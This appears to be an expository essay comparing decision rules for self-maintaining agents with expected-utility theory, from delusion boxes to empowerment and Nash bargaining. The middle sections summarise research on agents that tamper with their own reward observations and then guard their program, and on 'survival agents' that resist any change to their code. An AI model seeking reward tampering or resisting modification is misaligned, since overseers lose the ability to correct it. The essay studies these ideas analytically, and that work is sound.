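In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent's choice depends on whether missing probability means death or ignorance. The agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 at each step, and a reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Choosing 2 leaves half of the probability at that step missing. If missing probability means death, always choosing 2 has value 2/3 and always choosing 1 has value 1, so the agent chooses 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, in which every reward is 1, the lowest in the model. Wyeth and Hutter note that always choosing 2 then has a higher value, which comes to 4/3 by their formula. The agent takes the risk because the model contains nothing as bad as death. Adding 0 to the possible rewards lowers the value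 of always choosing 2 to 2/3 again.

Subtracting a constant from every reward does no harm under this interpretation, because it lowers the worst continuation too. Suppose the shift changes the cell's possible rewards from 0 and 1 to −2 and −1. Losing all its predictions is then worth −20, as in the last column of the table, and living is worth −10.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that their worst-case rule is equivalent to an ordinary expected utility. They treat the missing probability as the probability that the history breaks off, give each broken-off history the utility of its worst continuation, and take the average. This average is linear in the probabilities, so the ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, including independence, which the earlier criterion that gave extra weight to the worst result violated.

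Both interpretations therefore keep expected utility, but they allow different utility functions. In Wyeth and Hutter's more general version of the death interpretation, a history that ends at step 40 can have any utility, as long as the utility function is continuous in a suitable sense. The ignorance interpretation gives that history the utility of its worst continuation, so it can't represent an agent with negative rewards that prefers death because death ends its losses. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

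### Whose utility judges a changed agent?

A dead agent has no preferences, but an agent whose decision rule has been rewritten has new ones. Suppose a cell's penalty for rupture is L = 2,000, so the safe site is worth 5 to it and the rich site is worth 9.95 − 10, or −0.05. A virus offers the cell 3 extra units of food in exchange for replacing its decision rule with one that counts rupture only as a missed meal. A cell with that rule always goes to the rich site. Should the cell accept?

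| Who chooses the site later | Whose utility judges | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Original cell | 8 | 5 |
| New rule | Original cell | 2.95 | 5 |
| New rule | Rewritten cell | 12.95 | 5 |

The first row contains a factual mistake, because the cell expects to collect the 3 units and then go to the safe site, but by then it will have a different rule. The other two rows show the same outcome but assign it different values.

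Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, build the second row into a formula. Their agents resemble AIXI, but each agent's program is part of the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. For an ordinary agent, the value of action a after history h is

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a)[w·u(h′) + max v(h′, a′)],

where ρ(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o, h′ is the history with a and o added, w is a weight for time, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. For an agent that can be overwritten, it becomes

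v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a)[w·u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))].

Here c is the program that the environment returns, and c(h′) is the action that program will take. The agent now bases its calculation on what its successor will actually do, instead of assuming that it will choose the best action later. But u is still the original utility function, so the agent judges its successor's whole lifetime by its present standards.

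The vNM theorem doesn't require judging the change by the original cell's ranking, because it concerns one ranking at a time and doesn't connect the original cell's ranking to the rewritten cell's. But the original ranking is the only one that exists when the cell chooses. And if the choice were judged by the successor's utility, a cell could do well by turning itself into something whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

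If each cell instead judges its own life, the original cell's life scores 5 on its scale and the rewritten cell's life scores 12.95 on its own. These scores can't be meaningfully compared without a further assumption, because the zero of each scale is arbitrary.

### Giving up the power to choose

An agent that judges everything by its original utility may still decide to stop being an agent. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the "Simpleton Gambit" to discuss whether self-modifying agents would change themselves to their own detriment. A utility maximizer would accept the gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that it become unable to do anything but some default action.

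Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's ordinary life gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and the offer gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The discounted totals are 8 and 10. If a false offer gives no reward, the agent should accept when it is more than 80% confident that the offer is genuine. The four axioms do not assign value to the ability to choose beyond the value of what it brings.

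The utility function can include that value. Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent" whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The agent can still learn, because its memories are in the history it receives and not in the program. But its utility is 0 whether the program is improved or deleted.

A survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it one step later. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even the best way to stay intact, the agent won't find out.

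Survival can matter just as much to an agent whose utility function doesn't mention it. Ring and Orseau give their agents access to a "delusion box", a device for altering their own observations. An agent that maximizes an observed reward will set the reward to its maximum and keep it there. It then has only one thing left to lose, the program that operates the box. In a special case where the environment can replace this program only with one that sets the observation to 0, the agent gets full reward exactly as long as its program is intact. Its utility function has become the survival agent's, and the best plan for one is the best plan for the other. (Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by arguments, since they don't prove all of them rigorously.)

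By contrast, an agent that seeks knowledge usually leaves the box alone, because it gains nothing from observations it wrote itself. It still protects its program, which it needs in order to learn, but an intact program alone doesn't satisfy it. In expected-utility theory, self-maintenance can therefore be a goal, a means to another goal, or something the agent gives up for enough utility in return.

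### An agent that its environment computes

The environment stores the programs of Ring and Orseau's overwritable agents, but a separate, infinitely fast device runs them. A cell has no such device, since the chemistry that controls it obeys the same laws as its surroundings.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the device. Let πₜ be the agent's entire contents at step t, program and memory together. The environment ρ gives the probability of each πₜ from everything that came before, and the value of a partial history is

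V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁)[γₜu(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum is over the possible contents πₜ and γₜ is the discount. This formula contains no actions and no maximum. Whatever the agent "chooses" is something the environment computes from the agent's contents, in the same way that it computes the weather.

Maximization happens only before the agent starts running. Among initial programs π₁ up to a fixed length in bits, the best agent is the one with the highest V(π₁). Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, make genuine choices, and that programmers are also part of the environment.

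Orseau and Ring's example is a world made of a grid of squares that turn on and off by simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a block of squares, part of which forms a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial block is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. Critch's definition of a living system also requires a decision rule that perpetuates itself, but here the reward for persistence is in the designer's utility function. Orseau and Ring point out that the block need not represent that function.

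Once the block starts to interact with its surroundings, the boundary between them may blur or vanish, and the heart may move away from the squares where it began. Orseau and Ring treat πₜ after the start as whichever part of the world the utility function examines, which could be the whole grid. They leave open whether the initial program, the utility function or something else determines who the agent is, and therefore what it means for the agent to die.

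A designer can assign a number to every history of the grid and calculate V without saying which squares are the agent. Anyone who wants to attribute the utility function to the agent has to say which squares those are.

### The decision procedure as part of an outcome

Two agents that work differently inside can share a utility function, but the difference matters when the environment responds to it. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Similarly, two bacteria might feed at the same sites in the same order, but a virus might bind to the receptors of only one. To predict what happens to each, we have to know its mechanism as well as its choices.

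The mechanism can then be part of the outcome, because it is part of the world's state. A biologist could toss a coin to decide whether to insert gene A or gene B into a cell, and could rank such lotteries like any others. The biologist still has to limit which details count, as with other fine-grained outcomes.

Outcomes that refer to the choice the agent is now making are harder to handle. One example is "5 units of food, eaten by a cell that never gambles". The axioms require a ranking of every mixture, including an even chance of this outcome or rupture. But a cell that chose this mixture would have gambled, so it couldn't receive the outcome as described, and the ranking would have to include lotteries that nobody could offer. A designer avoids this problem by ranking programs for the cell and using a coin toss to select which one to install, since the designer's coin toss isn't a gamble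 by the cell.

Agents that are part of the world they reason about also change that world by calculating. A cell that uses 1 unit of food to compare two sites changes the totals it is comparing, and deciding whether the comparison is worth that unit takes a further calculation, and so on. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by evaluating every program from outside and selecting the best, which may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better.

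In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) adapt Orseau and Ring's model to agents that need a mathematical proof before they approve a change to themselves. If the agent's reasoning system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve obviously good ones. A utility function over histories doesn't specify which proofs the agent should trust.

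Memory raises a similar issue. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) reports that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, there are environments in which only truly random behavior is optimal. For example, a cell might have to visit the left site once and the right site once, in either order, but lose its memory between visits. A cell that always goes left or always goes right fails, while one that tosses a coin on each visit succeeds half the time.

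This doesn't violate independence, because "toss a coin on each visit" is a third program and not a mixture of the other two.

### Ranking histories from outside

The vNM theorem still applies to the designer: if the designer's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the axioms, it has a utility function. Each initial program leads to one such lottery, and the designer prefers the program with the highest expected utility. This holds even if the agent in a given history dies at step 2, divides, or turns into something else. The theorem applies in the same way to an observer who ranks histories, and to the cell itself at the moment of choosing.

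A utility function doesn't guarantee that there is a best program. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, with no discounting. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but never pressing gives none, so for every plan there is a better one. Orseau and Ring's limit on program length guarantees a best program, because only finitely many programs fit within the limit.

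We also no longer learn much about the agent from the theorem. The program that scores highest for the designer may not make choices at all. For example, it could be a solid wall of squares, if that protects the heart better than any clever pattern. If the program does make choices, its own ranking can differ from the designer's, just as the best guard dog for a house need not care about property.

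The axioms also don't link an agent's ranking before a change to its ranking afterwards. Suppose a cell gives up 1 unit of food to move from warm water to cool water. A virus then alters the cell so that it prefers warm water, and it gives up another unit to move back. Like the victim of a money pump, it is back where it started with 2 fewer units, although both of its rankings satisfied all four axioms. An observer who recorded only the two moves and assumed the cell had not changed would conclude that it preferred each temperature to the other.

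## Models of self-regulation with and without reward

A designer can rank histories without knowing how an agent might keep itself intact. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have proposed several mechanisms. Some of their agents earn a reward for eating when hungry, and others supposedly have no reward. Each model has an explicit rule for scoring plans, so we can check the rule against the vNM axioms.

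### Reward as relief

Homeostasis keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and other variables near their best levels, or set points. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their "drive", the discomfort of being away from a set point. His theory couldn't explain why animals sometimes eat before they are hungry. In papers from 2011 and 2014, Keramati and Gutkin addressed this by combining drive with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize its total discounted reward.

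They defined the drive of an agent in internal state x as

d(x) = (Σ |xᵢ* − xᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where xᵢ is the level of the i-th variable, xᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are whole numbers. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls. Let n and m both be 2, and suppose a cell is 3 units short of sugar and 4 units short of nitrogen. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Taking in 3 units of sugar lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. If the cell lacked only sugar, the same meal would earn a reward of 3.

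Discounting keeps an agent that is rewarded for reducing its drive from gaining by starving itself and then eating. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell that lets its drive rise from 0 to 4 and then eats until it returns to 0 gets −4, followed by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, for a net loss of 0.4.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, prove the general result for continuous time. The reward at time s is r(s) = −d′(s), the rate at which the drive is falling. An agent at time t with discount factor γ then has a total reward V and a total deviation J, where both integrals run from t to infinity:

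V = ∫ γ^(s−t) r(s) ds

J = ∫ γ^(s−t) d(s) ds.

Integrating V by parts gives

V = −[γ^(s−t) d(s)] + ln(γ) ∫ γ^(s−t) d(s) ds = d(t) + ln(γ)J.

The expression in brackets, evaluated from s = t to infinity, contributes only d(t), because the drive is bounded and its discounted value goes to zero. Since the agent can't change its present drive d(t) and ln(γ) is negative, the plan with the largest total reward is the one with the smallest total deviation.

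In the language of the expected-utility theorem, V is a positive affine transformation of −J for any given starting state. Seeking relief and avoiding discomfort are two ways of writing the same utility function over histories, and an agent that maximizes its expected value satisfies all four axioms. (The lemma needs discounting. If γ is 1, the total reward is just the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent doesn't care how long it stays hungry in between.)

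### Bodies that drift, and lives that end

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set point can stay there forever without doing anything to maintain it. In Laurencon and colleagues' model, the internal state also drifts by itself, so the agent has to keep correcting it.

They tested this version in a simulated two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Too much muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking. After too long without sleep, it could do nothing but sleep. It started without knowing how its body or surroundings responded to its actions. As it explored, it trained one neural network to predict those responses and another to estimate J.

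Laurencon and colleagues plotted a trained agent's estimate of J at each place in the space when it completely lacked one resource and was otherwise at its set point. The estimates were lower near the missing resource, so the agent had learned which places were good for which needs. The plot doesn't show how long the agent survived, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

The lemma also assumes that the integrals never stop. Suppose the agent dies at time T and we add up its rewards only until then. Integrating by parts now gives

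V = d(t) − γ^(T−t) d(T) + ln(γ)J,

where J also stops at T. The extra term is exactly what the agent would lose by staying at its final drive forever. An agent that maximizes reward up to its death therefore treats death as being frozen in its last discomfort. An agent that minimizes deviation up to its death treats death as permanent satisfaction, since no more discomfort accumulates.

The two agents can disagree about whether to live. If a cell's drive will stay at 4 while it lives, the reward maximizer is indifferent between living and dying immediately, while the deviation minimizer prefers to die. If the drive is about to rise to 6 and stay there, both prefer to die. The equivalence holds again once a modeller specifies the drive of a dead agent and uses it in both formulas.

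A common variation gives the agent another task and subtracts a penalty for an unhealthy body. In *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), the reward is the task reward minus λ times a cost for leaving the preferred internal ranges. Candia-Rivera suggests this may prevent success at the task from compensating for severe internal instability. A weighted sum doesn't ensure this by itself. If λ is 10 and the cost is 3, the penalty is 30, so a task reward of 31 outweighs it. Capping task rewards below 30 would prevent that trade, but the agent would still accept a small enough probability of the damage in exchange for a task reward. Like the cell with a finite L, this agent satisfies continuity.

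### Planning by reachability

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) presents a "Self-Preserving Agent" as proof that a system can preserve itself without receiving a reward signal or maximizing reward. The agent has a simulated physiology and can get trapped in an absorbing state if it fails to make and carry out suitable plans. It predicts where and when each plan will end and what will happen to its body in the meantime.

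Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop this way of planning further. They replace the reward function with two probabilities for each state x and action a. The first, g(x, a), is the probability that the action completes the goal. The second, c(x, a), is the probability that it violates no constraint, such as "don't die of thirst". The best achievable chance of success from x is

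κ(x) = max [gc + (1 − g)c Σ P(x′ | x, a)κ(x′)],

where the maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states x′. The first term covers success now. The second covers the case in which the agent neither succeeds nor fails now but succeeds later.

In their main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain range. It needs a key to open the mountain pass, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The badger must fetch the key before it picks up anything whose smell might wake the bear, and it must drink at a lake to stay alive. Its plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7.

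This ranking of plans has a utility function that gives each history 1 if the goal is completed before any constraint is violated, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then κ, just as the chance of surviving to a fixed date was an expected utility. The formula is also a Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation for the value of a state, with gc as the reward and (1 − g)c as a discount that varies with the state and action.

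In the full method, when several actions have exactly the same chance of success, Ringstrom and Schrater's agent picks the one with the shortest expected time to success. This ranking is lexicographic, like that of the cell that used food only to break ties in safety, so it violates one axiom, continuity, but satisfies independence. Success in 10 steps, success in 20 steps and failure could have the utilities (1, −10), (1, −20) and (0, 0).

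### What dropping the reward achieves

Ringstrom and Schrater object to reward mainly because it hides information. A plan with a value of −7 might involve many small penalties or a slight chance of a disaster, and the total doesn't show which. Their agent instead stores, for each plan, the probability of ending in each state at each time, and it records successes and failures separately.

The agent can then join plans. If one plan brings a cell to shelter with a probability of 0.9, and another takes it from there to food with a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.72, and the stored probabilities show at which stage the other 28% of attempts fail. They also make it easier to plan for several bodily needs. If the badger will die of thirst after 20 steps, it can combine a forecast of its thirst with the separately calculated arrival times at the lake, without solving the problem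 again for every combination of position and thirst.

These are advantages in how an agent computes its choices. A badger with a reward of 1 for a delivery, no discounting and no further rewards after a violation would make the same choices, apart from ties. Ringstrom and Schrater show that if nothing is random and there is a single goal, the value function of an ordinary shortest-path problem contains all the timing and success information that their method records. Their work therefore supports the claim that a self-preserving agent needs no separate reward signal, but not the stronger claim that a utility function can't represent such an agent.

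### Choosing goals by empowerment

A planner of this kind still needs goals. Ringstrom's agent chooses them by their effect on its empowerment, the greatest amount of information its actions can carry about what happens later:

max I(actions; later observations),

where the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions. A cell that can reliably reach any of eight sites has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead cell has none. Ringstrom's agent picks the sequence of plans that increases its empowerment most, so it avoids internal states that would end its control over its body and surroundings.

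Whether a preference for empowerment satisfies independence depends on when the agent takes the average. Suppose a plan may leave a cell with either of two kinds of flagellum. The first kind turns the cell left on a "left" signal and right on a "right" signal, and the second reverses these effects. The cell has 1 bit of empowerment with either kind.

If the agent calculates the empowerment of each final state and averages the results, an even mixture of the two is worth 1 bit. Empowerment is then an ordinary utility of states, and all four axioms hold. But if the cell never finds out which flagellum it has, its signals give it no control over its direction. An agent that calculates the empowerment of the uncertain situation as a whole therefore gives the mixture 0 bits. It ranks the mixture below both of its parts, which violates independence in the same way as the toss between a copying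 and an inverting membrane.

Leibfried and colleagues proposed a formula in 2019 that combines reward and empowerment, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on it. At each step, the agent gets a multiple of

log [q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and q(a | s′, s) is the probability that it took that action, inferred from the next state s′. Suppose a cell can go left or right, and each direction leads to a different site. If it always goes left or always goes right, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. If it picks a direction by flipping a fair coin, the score is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, whichever way it goes.

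The cell therefore strictly prefers a coin toss between two directions to either direction, even though it ranks the two equally. This violates independence, as the composite agent's preference for a coin toss did, unless the outcomes are defined to include the chances.

### Utility and curiosity in active inference

Active inference applies Friston's free-energy principle to choice. The agent has a probability distribution P(o) over its own observations, and it favors plans that lead to observations with a high probability under P. In most models P encodes set points, so a cell that needs sugar gives a high probability to sensing sugar. Plans, or policies, are scored by their expected free energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, breaks this score down for each time step as

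G = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))].

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state of the world if it follows the policy, and Q(s | o) is its belief after also observing o. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the observation changes the belief. The agent prefers lower values of G, so it seeks a high average of log P(o) and a large change in its beliefs. The first term acts as an expected utility, with log P(o) as the utility of an observation, and the second term is information gain.

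We can turn any utility function over a finite list of observations into a distribution P by making P(o) proportional to e^u(o). For the cell with two feeding sites and L = 990, dividing the food scale by 100 gives utilities of 0.10 for 10 units, 0.05 for 5 units and −9.90 for rupture. Their probabilities under P are about 51.25%, 48.75% and 0.002%. If we consider only the utility term, the cell is still indifferent between the safe site and the rich site with its 0.5% risk of rupture.

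Information gain breaks the tie. Suppose the cell treats its own condition after feeding as a hidden state that it can observe exactly. At the safe site it knows the result in advance and learns nothing. At the rich site it learns whether it has ruptured, for an average gain of about 0.031 (using natural logarithms). Because we divided the food scale by 100, this gain is worth about 3 units of food; otherwise it would be worth only 0.03. The cell therefore goes to the rich site, partly because it might rupture there. In expected-utility theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it changes how much risk the cell will take to gain information.

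An expected-utility maximizer will also give something up to get information, but only if the information might change a later choice or its utility function assigns value to the information itself. The active inference agent values information even when it can't change any later choice.

### When the rule reduces to expected utility

Kiefer gives a second breakdown of the same score:

G = D(Q(o) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

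The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in a given state. If the cell observes its condition exactly, ambiguity is zero, and G is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the preferred ones.

This conflicts sharply with independence. A site that gives 10 units for certain scores −ln 0.5125, or about 0.67, and one that gives 5 units for certain scores about 0.72, which is slightly worse. But a site that gives 10 units, 5 units or rupture with exactly the probabilities in P scores 0, so the cell prefers it to a guaranteed 10 units, even though 10 units is the best outcome that site can give.

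The rule ranks policies by expected utility if they all have the same information gain. This happens, for example, when the agent knows which hidden state each policy leads to and only the observation is random. In the feeding example, we could treat the cell's location as the hidden state and its meal or rupture as the observation. The cell knows where it will be, so it gains no information about the hidden state. G then equals −E[log P(o)], and the two sites are tied again. Whether the cell satisfies independence therefore depends on whether the modeller treats rupture as a hidden state or as a random observation.

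The agent can differ from an expected-utility maximizer in two further ways. In some versions Kiefer describes, P is the agent's own predictive model with its actions averaged out, rather than a separate list of preferences, so learning can change the utilities as well as the beliefs. The agent also picks its policies at random, with a higher probability for those that score better. If two policies differ in G by 1 and in nothing else, it picks the better one about 73% of the time. A utility function can describe how such an agent scores its options without predicting each choice.

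### Do living systems minimize surprise?

Bruineberg and colleagues describe the free-energy principle as starting from the assumption that living systems minimize variational free energy, an upper bound on the surprise, −log P(o), of an observation o. Critch read a version of this theory in a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, and was encouraged that it divided an organism from its environment in nearly the same way he did. But in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he calls the assumption that the system is a minimizer "a crucial mistake", for three reasons.

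- Many organisms are better described as satisficers, which settle for a good enough option, than as optimizers.
- The assumption overlooks bargains by which organisms could save energy and spend it on other goals of their own.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to perpetuate their functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimize surprise.

Kiefer's account suggests answers to Critch's first and third objections, though he wasn't replying to Critch. The agent samples its policies, so it doesn't always take the best one. P describes the observations typical of the states in which the system can persist. Any departure from the system's set points therefore counts as "surprise", and a cell that minimizes surprise in this sense is trying to stay alive.

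The first answer is only partly convincing. A satisficing cell that needs 5 units takes the first meal it finds that provides them, even if 10 units are just as easy to get, while a sampling cell leans towards the 10. In the version Kiefer favors, the probabilities of the policies also minimize a free energy, equal to the average of G minus the entropy of the policies. Sampling makes individual choices less than optimal but keeps the assumption that the system as a whole minimizes something. Expected-utility theory can accommodate a simple satisficer more easily. If every meal of at least 5 units has a utility of 1 and every smaller meal a utility of 0, all sufficient meals tie, and the cell can take whichever it meets first.

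The answer to the third objection works as long as the observations reflect the cell's real condition. Suppose a cell strongly expects to sense sugar, and a poison binds to its sugar receptors and activates them. The cell then observes exactly what it prefers while the poison destroys it. By Critch's criterion, the cell has failed, because its decision rule is about to stop working. A modeller can add observations to P until the cell would detect the poison, but the model then relies on the modeller's knowledge of what keeps a cell alive.

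### Seeking variety and avoiding death

The maximum occupancy principle, proposed by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, reverses the usual relation between exploration and reward. They see food and other rewards as means to staying alive, which in turn lets the agent keep doing varied things. In Kiefer's notation, the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of

αH(A | s) + βH(S′ | s, a).

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's actions in a state, and the second measures the variety of the states that may follow an action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Like the formula of Leibfried and colleagues, this one rewards an agent for being random, so an agent that counts only the first entropy prefers tossing a coin to choose between left and right over choosing either one with certainty.

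The objective has no term for survival, yet in experiments these agents avoid death and appear to pursue goals. Suppose a living cell always has four moves and uses them equally often, which gives 2 bits of action entropy per step. With α = 1, β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, an endless life is worth 20 bits. Death is worth 0 if it is an absorbing state with no actions and no change.

This concern for survival isn't absolute. A hungry cell with only two moves has a life worth 10 bits, and it would accept any risk of death below 50% for a meal that permanently gave it all four moves.

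Kiefer objects that these models assign zero entropy to death. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its environment breaks down and its contents disperse, which greatly increases physical entropy. Kiefer concludes that death should attract an agent that only maximizes entropy, unless the model already distinguishes the agent from its environment.

Extending the example shows this. Suppose the living cell's actions have somewhat unpredictable results, producing 1 bit of state entropy per step, while the scattered contents of a ruptured cell produce 5 bits. The table gives the total discounted value, in bits, of staying in each condition forever.

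| Condition | Actions only (α = 1, β = 0) | Actions and states (α = 1, β = 1) | Varied actions, predictable results (α = 1, β = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Dead, with nothing changing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead, with contents dispersing | 0 | 50 | −50 |

If both entropies count in the cell's favor, it avoids death only when the modeller leaves out the contents that disperse when it ruptures. If the modeller includes them, the cell prefers to rupture.

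Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this reversal in their experiments by using β = 0 by default. The scattered molecules still move, but their movements don't count as actions. This solution depends on the modeller having already decided which changes in the world are the agent's actions, and so having drawn a boundary. Kiefer makes the same point when he says that the hidden constraint lies in how the world is divided into actions and states.

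A negative β also makes the cell avoid rupture, because the agent then favors varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer notes that this setting approximates empowerment but departs from the spirit of the original principle. This setting also requires someone to specify the actions in advance.

In Kiefer's view, an agent should maximize entropy under an explicit constraint that its inside and outside stay conditionally independent. This is close to requiring zero infiltration and exfiltration in Critch's sense. But an agent that ranked every distribution with this conditional independence above every distribution without it would violate the independence axiom, for the same reason as the cell that preferred low infiltration.

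## Boundaries and the missing zero point in bargaining

An agent's boundary can also affect what it gets from other agents. Critch's most specific criticism of utility theory is that an agent's utilities have no natural zero. Bargaining theory needs a starting point, usually what each party would have without an agreement, and Critch proposes that the boundaries of living systems can supply it.

### Splitting 10 units of food

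Suppose two cells can collect 10 units of food by working together, and each wants as much as possible. Their utility functions don't determine how to divide it, since any division that gives both cells something is better for both than nothing. Repeated dealings don't determine it either, because several "folk theorems" in game theory show that a very large set of outcomes can be stable when players can make commitments or build reputations.

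Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, singled out the outcome in which the parties don't cooperate. Economists now call it the disagreement point. If it gives the parties utilities of d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If neither cell gets anything without a deal, the product is x(10 − x), where x is the first cell's share. It is highest at x = 5, so the cells split the food equally. If the first cell could instead stay at home and collect 4 units by itself, the product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), which is highest at x = 7. The first cell gets the 4 units it could have had anyway, plus half of the 6 units the two gain by cooperating.

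Nash derived the product from three conditions. No available agreement may be better for both parties than the one they choose. If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they must also choose it from any smaller part of that set that contains it. And if their situations are symmetric, they must gain equally.

Because utilities can be rescaled, the proof can set both fallbacks to 0 and the agreement with the highest product to (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities totaling more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the agreements therefore fit inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) on its edge. If everything in the square were available, the first and third conditions would require choosing (1, 1). By the second condition, it remains the choice when only the original agreements are available.

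In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. The best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. Nobody has to compare Bill's units with Jack's, since doubling all of Bill's utilities doubles every product without changing which trade is best.

The number assigned to the disagreement point doesn't matter either. If we add 100 to all the first cell's utilities, its fallback becomes 104 and the agreement gives it 107, but it still gets 7 units of food. The solution depends only on which outcome follows if the talks fail, and the vNM axioms don't specify that outcome.

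### When the other party can invade

Suppose the second cell can ruin the first cell's home site without losing anything itself. If the talks fail, the first cell now gets 0 instead of 4, so the split goes back to 5 and 5. The second cell gains 2 units from the threat, even if it never invades.

Nash set this case aside in 1950 by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. In effect, he gave each party a perfectly defended boundary. (He also assumed that each knows the other's tastes fully, so his bargainers have no protection against leaks of information.)

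Critch points out that a fallback usually depends on what happens during the negotiation. Someone who receives an unacceptable threat in a business meeting may call the police instead of going home. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, finds a similar mistake in practical advice. Many negotiators describe their fallback, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), as independent of the other side.

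A fallback is constant only if something protects it, and Critch suggests looking for protections that exist before the negotiation starts. If a strong physical boundary surrounds each party, each can withdraw behind its own and use its resources there. If not, a social convention may protect the boundary. If there is no convention, we can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before entering the negotiation. Critch labels this part of his post "research ideas" and gives no formula.

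The proposal does not change the expected-utility theorem, which applies to one ranking at a time. Each cell's ranking can satisfy all four axioms whether or not the other cell can invade. A disagreement point, however, depends on what two agents can do to each other.

The proposal also doesn't put the zero of a cell's own scale at the line between intact and ruptured. Two cells with equally sound membranes can have fallbacks of 4 units and 1 unit, because one has a better home site. A cell whose boundary is respected can still end up with a very poor bargain. Suppose the first cell will starve without at least 1 unit, and starving is as bad for it as a rupture, at −990. For any share x that keeps it alive, the product is then (x + 990)(10 − x), which is highest at the smallest such share, 1 unit. The second cell gets the other 9 units without touching the first cell's membrane.

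A protected home could also have a weaker effect, by setting only a minimum on the first cell's share. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which some of the parties could leave as a group. They subtract each party's disagreement payoff, as Nash did, but they treat what a group could get by leaving as only a constraint on the agreement. If we treated the first cell's 4 units as such a constraint and kept the disagreement point at (0, 0), the cells would split the food 5 and 5, since 5 is more than 4. So even if both cells accept that the home site is off limits, the boundary doesn't determine whether the first cell gets 7 units or 5.

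### Threats as part of the game

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, published three years after his first paper, Nash (1953) has each player choose a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then apply the product formula. Each therefore picks the threat that leads to the best final agreement for itself.

For two cells that can divide 10 units in any way, with utility equal to food, the formula gives the first cell

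5 + (t₁ − t₂)/2,

where t₁ and t₂ are the cells' payoffs if both carry out their threats. The second cell gets the rest.

| What the second cell will do if talks fail | Payoffs without a deal | Split of the 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the home site alone | 4 and 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Ruin it at a cost of 1 | 0 and −1 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Ruin it at a cost of 6 | 0 and −6 | 8 and 2 |
| Take its 4 units at no cost | 0 and 4 | 3 and 7 |

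Only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so threatening to ruin the site helps the second cell if carrying out the threat would lower its own payoff by less than 4 units. This gives Critch's "physically strong" boundary a definite meaning in the example. A fence around the site protects the first cell's fallback if breaking through would lower the second cell's payoff at least as much as the first cell's.

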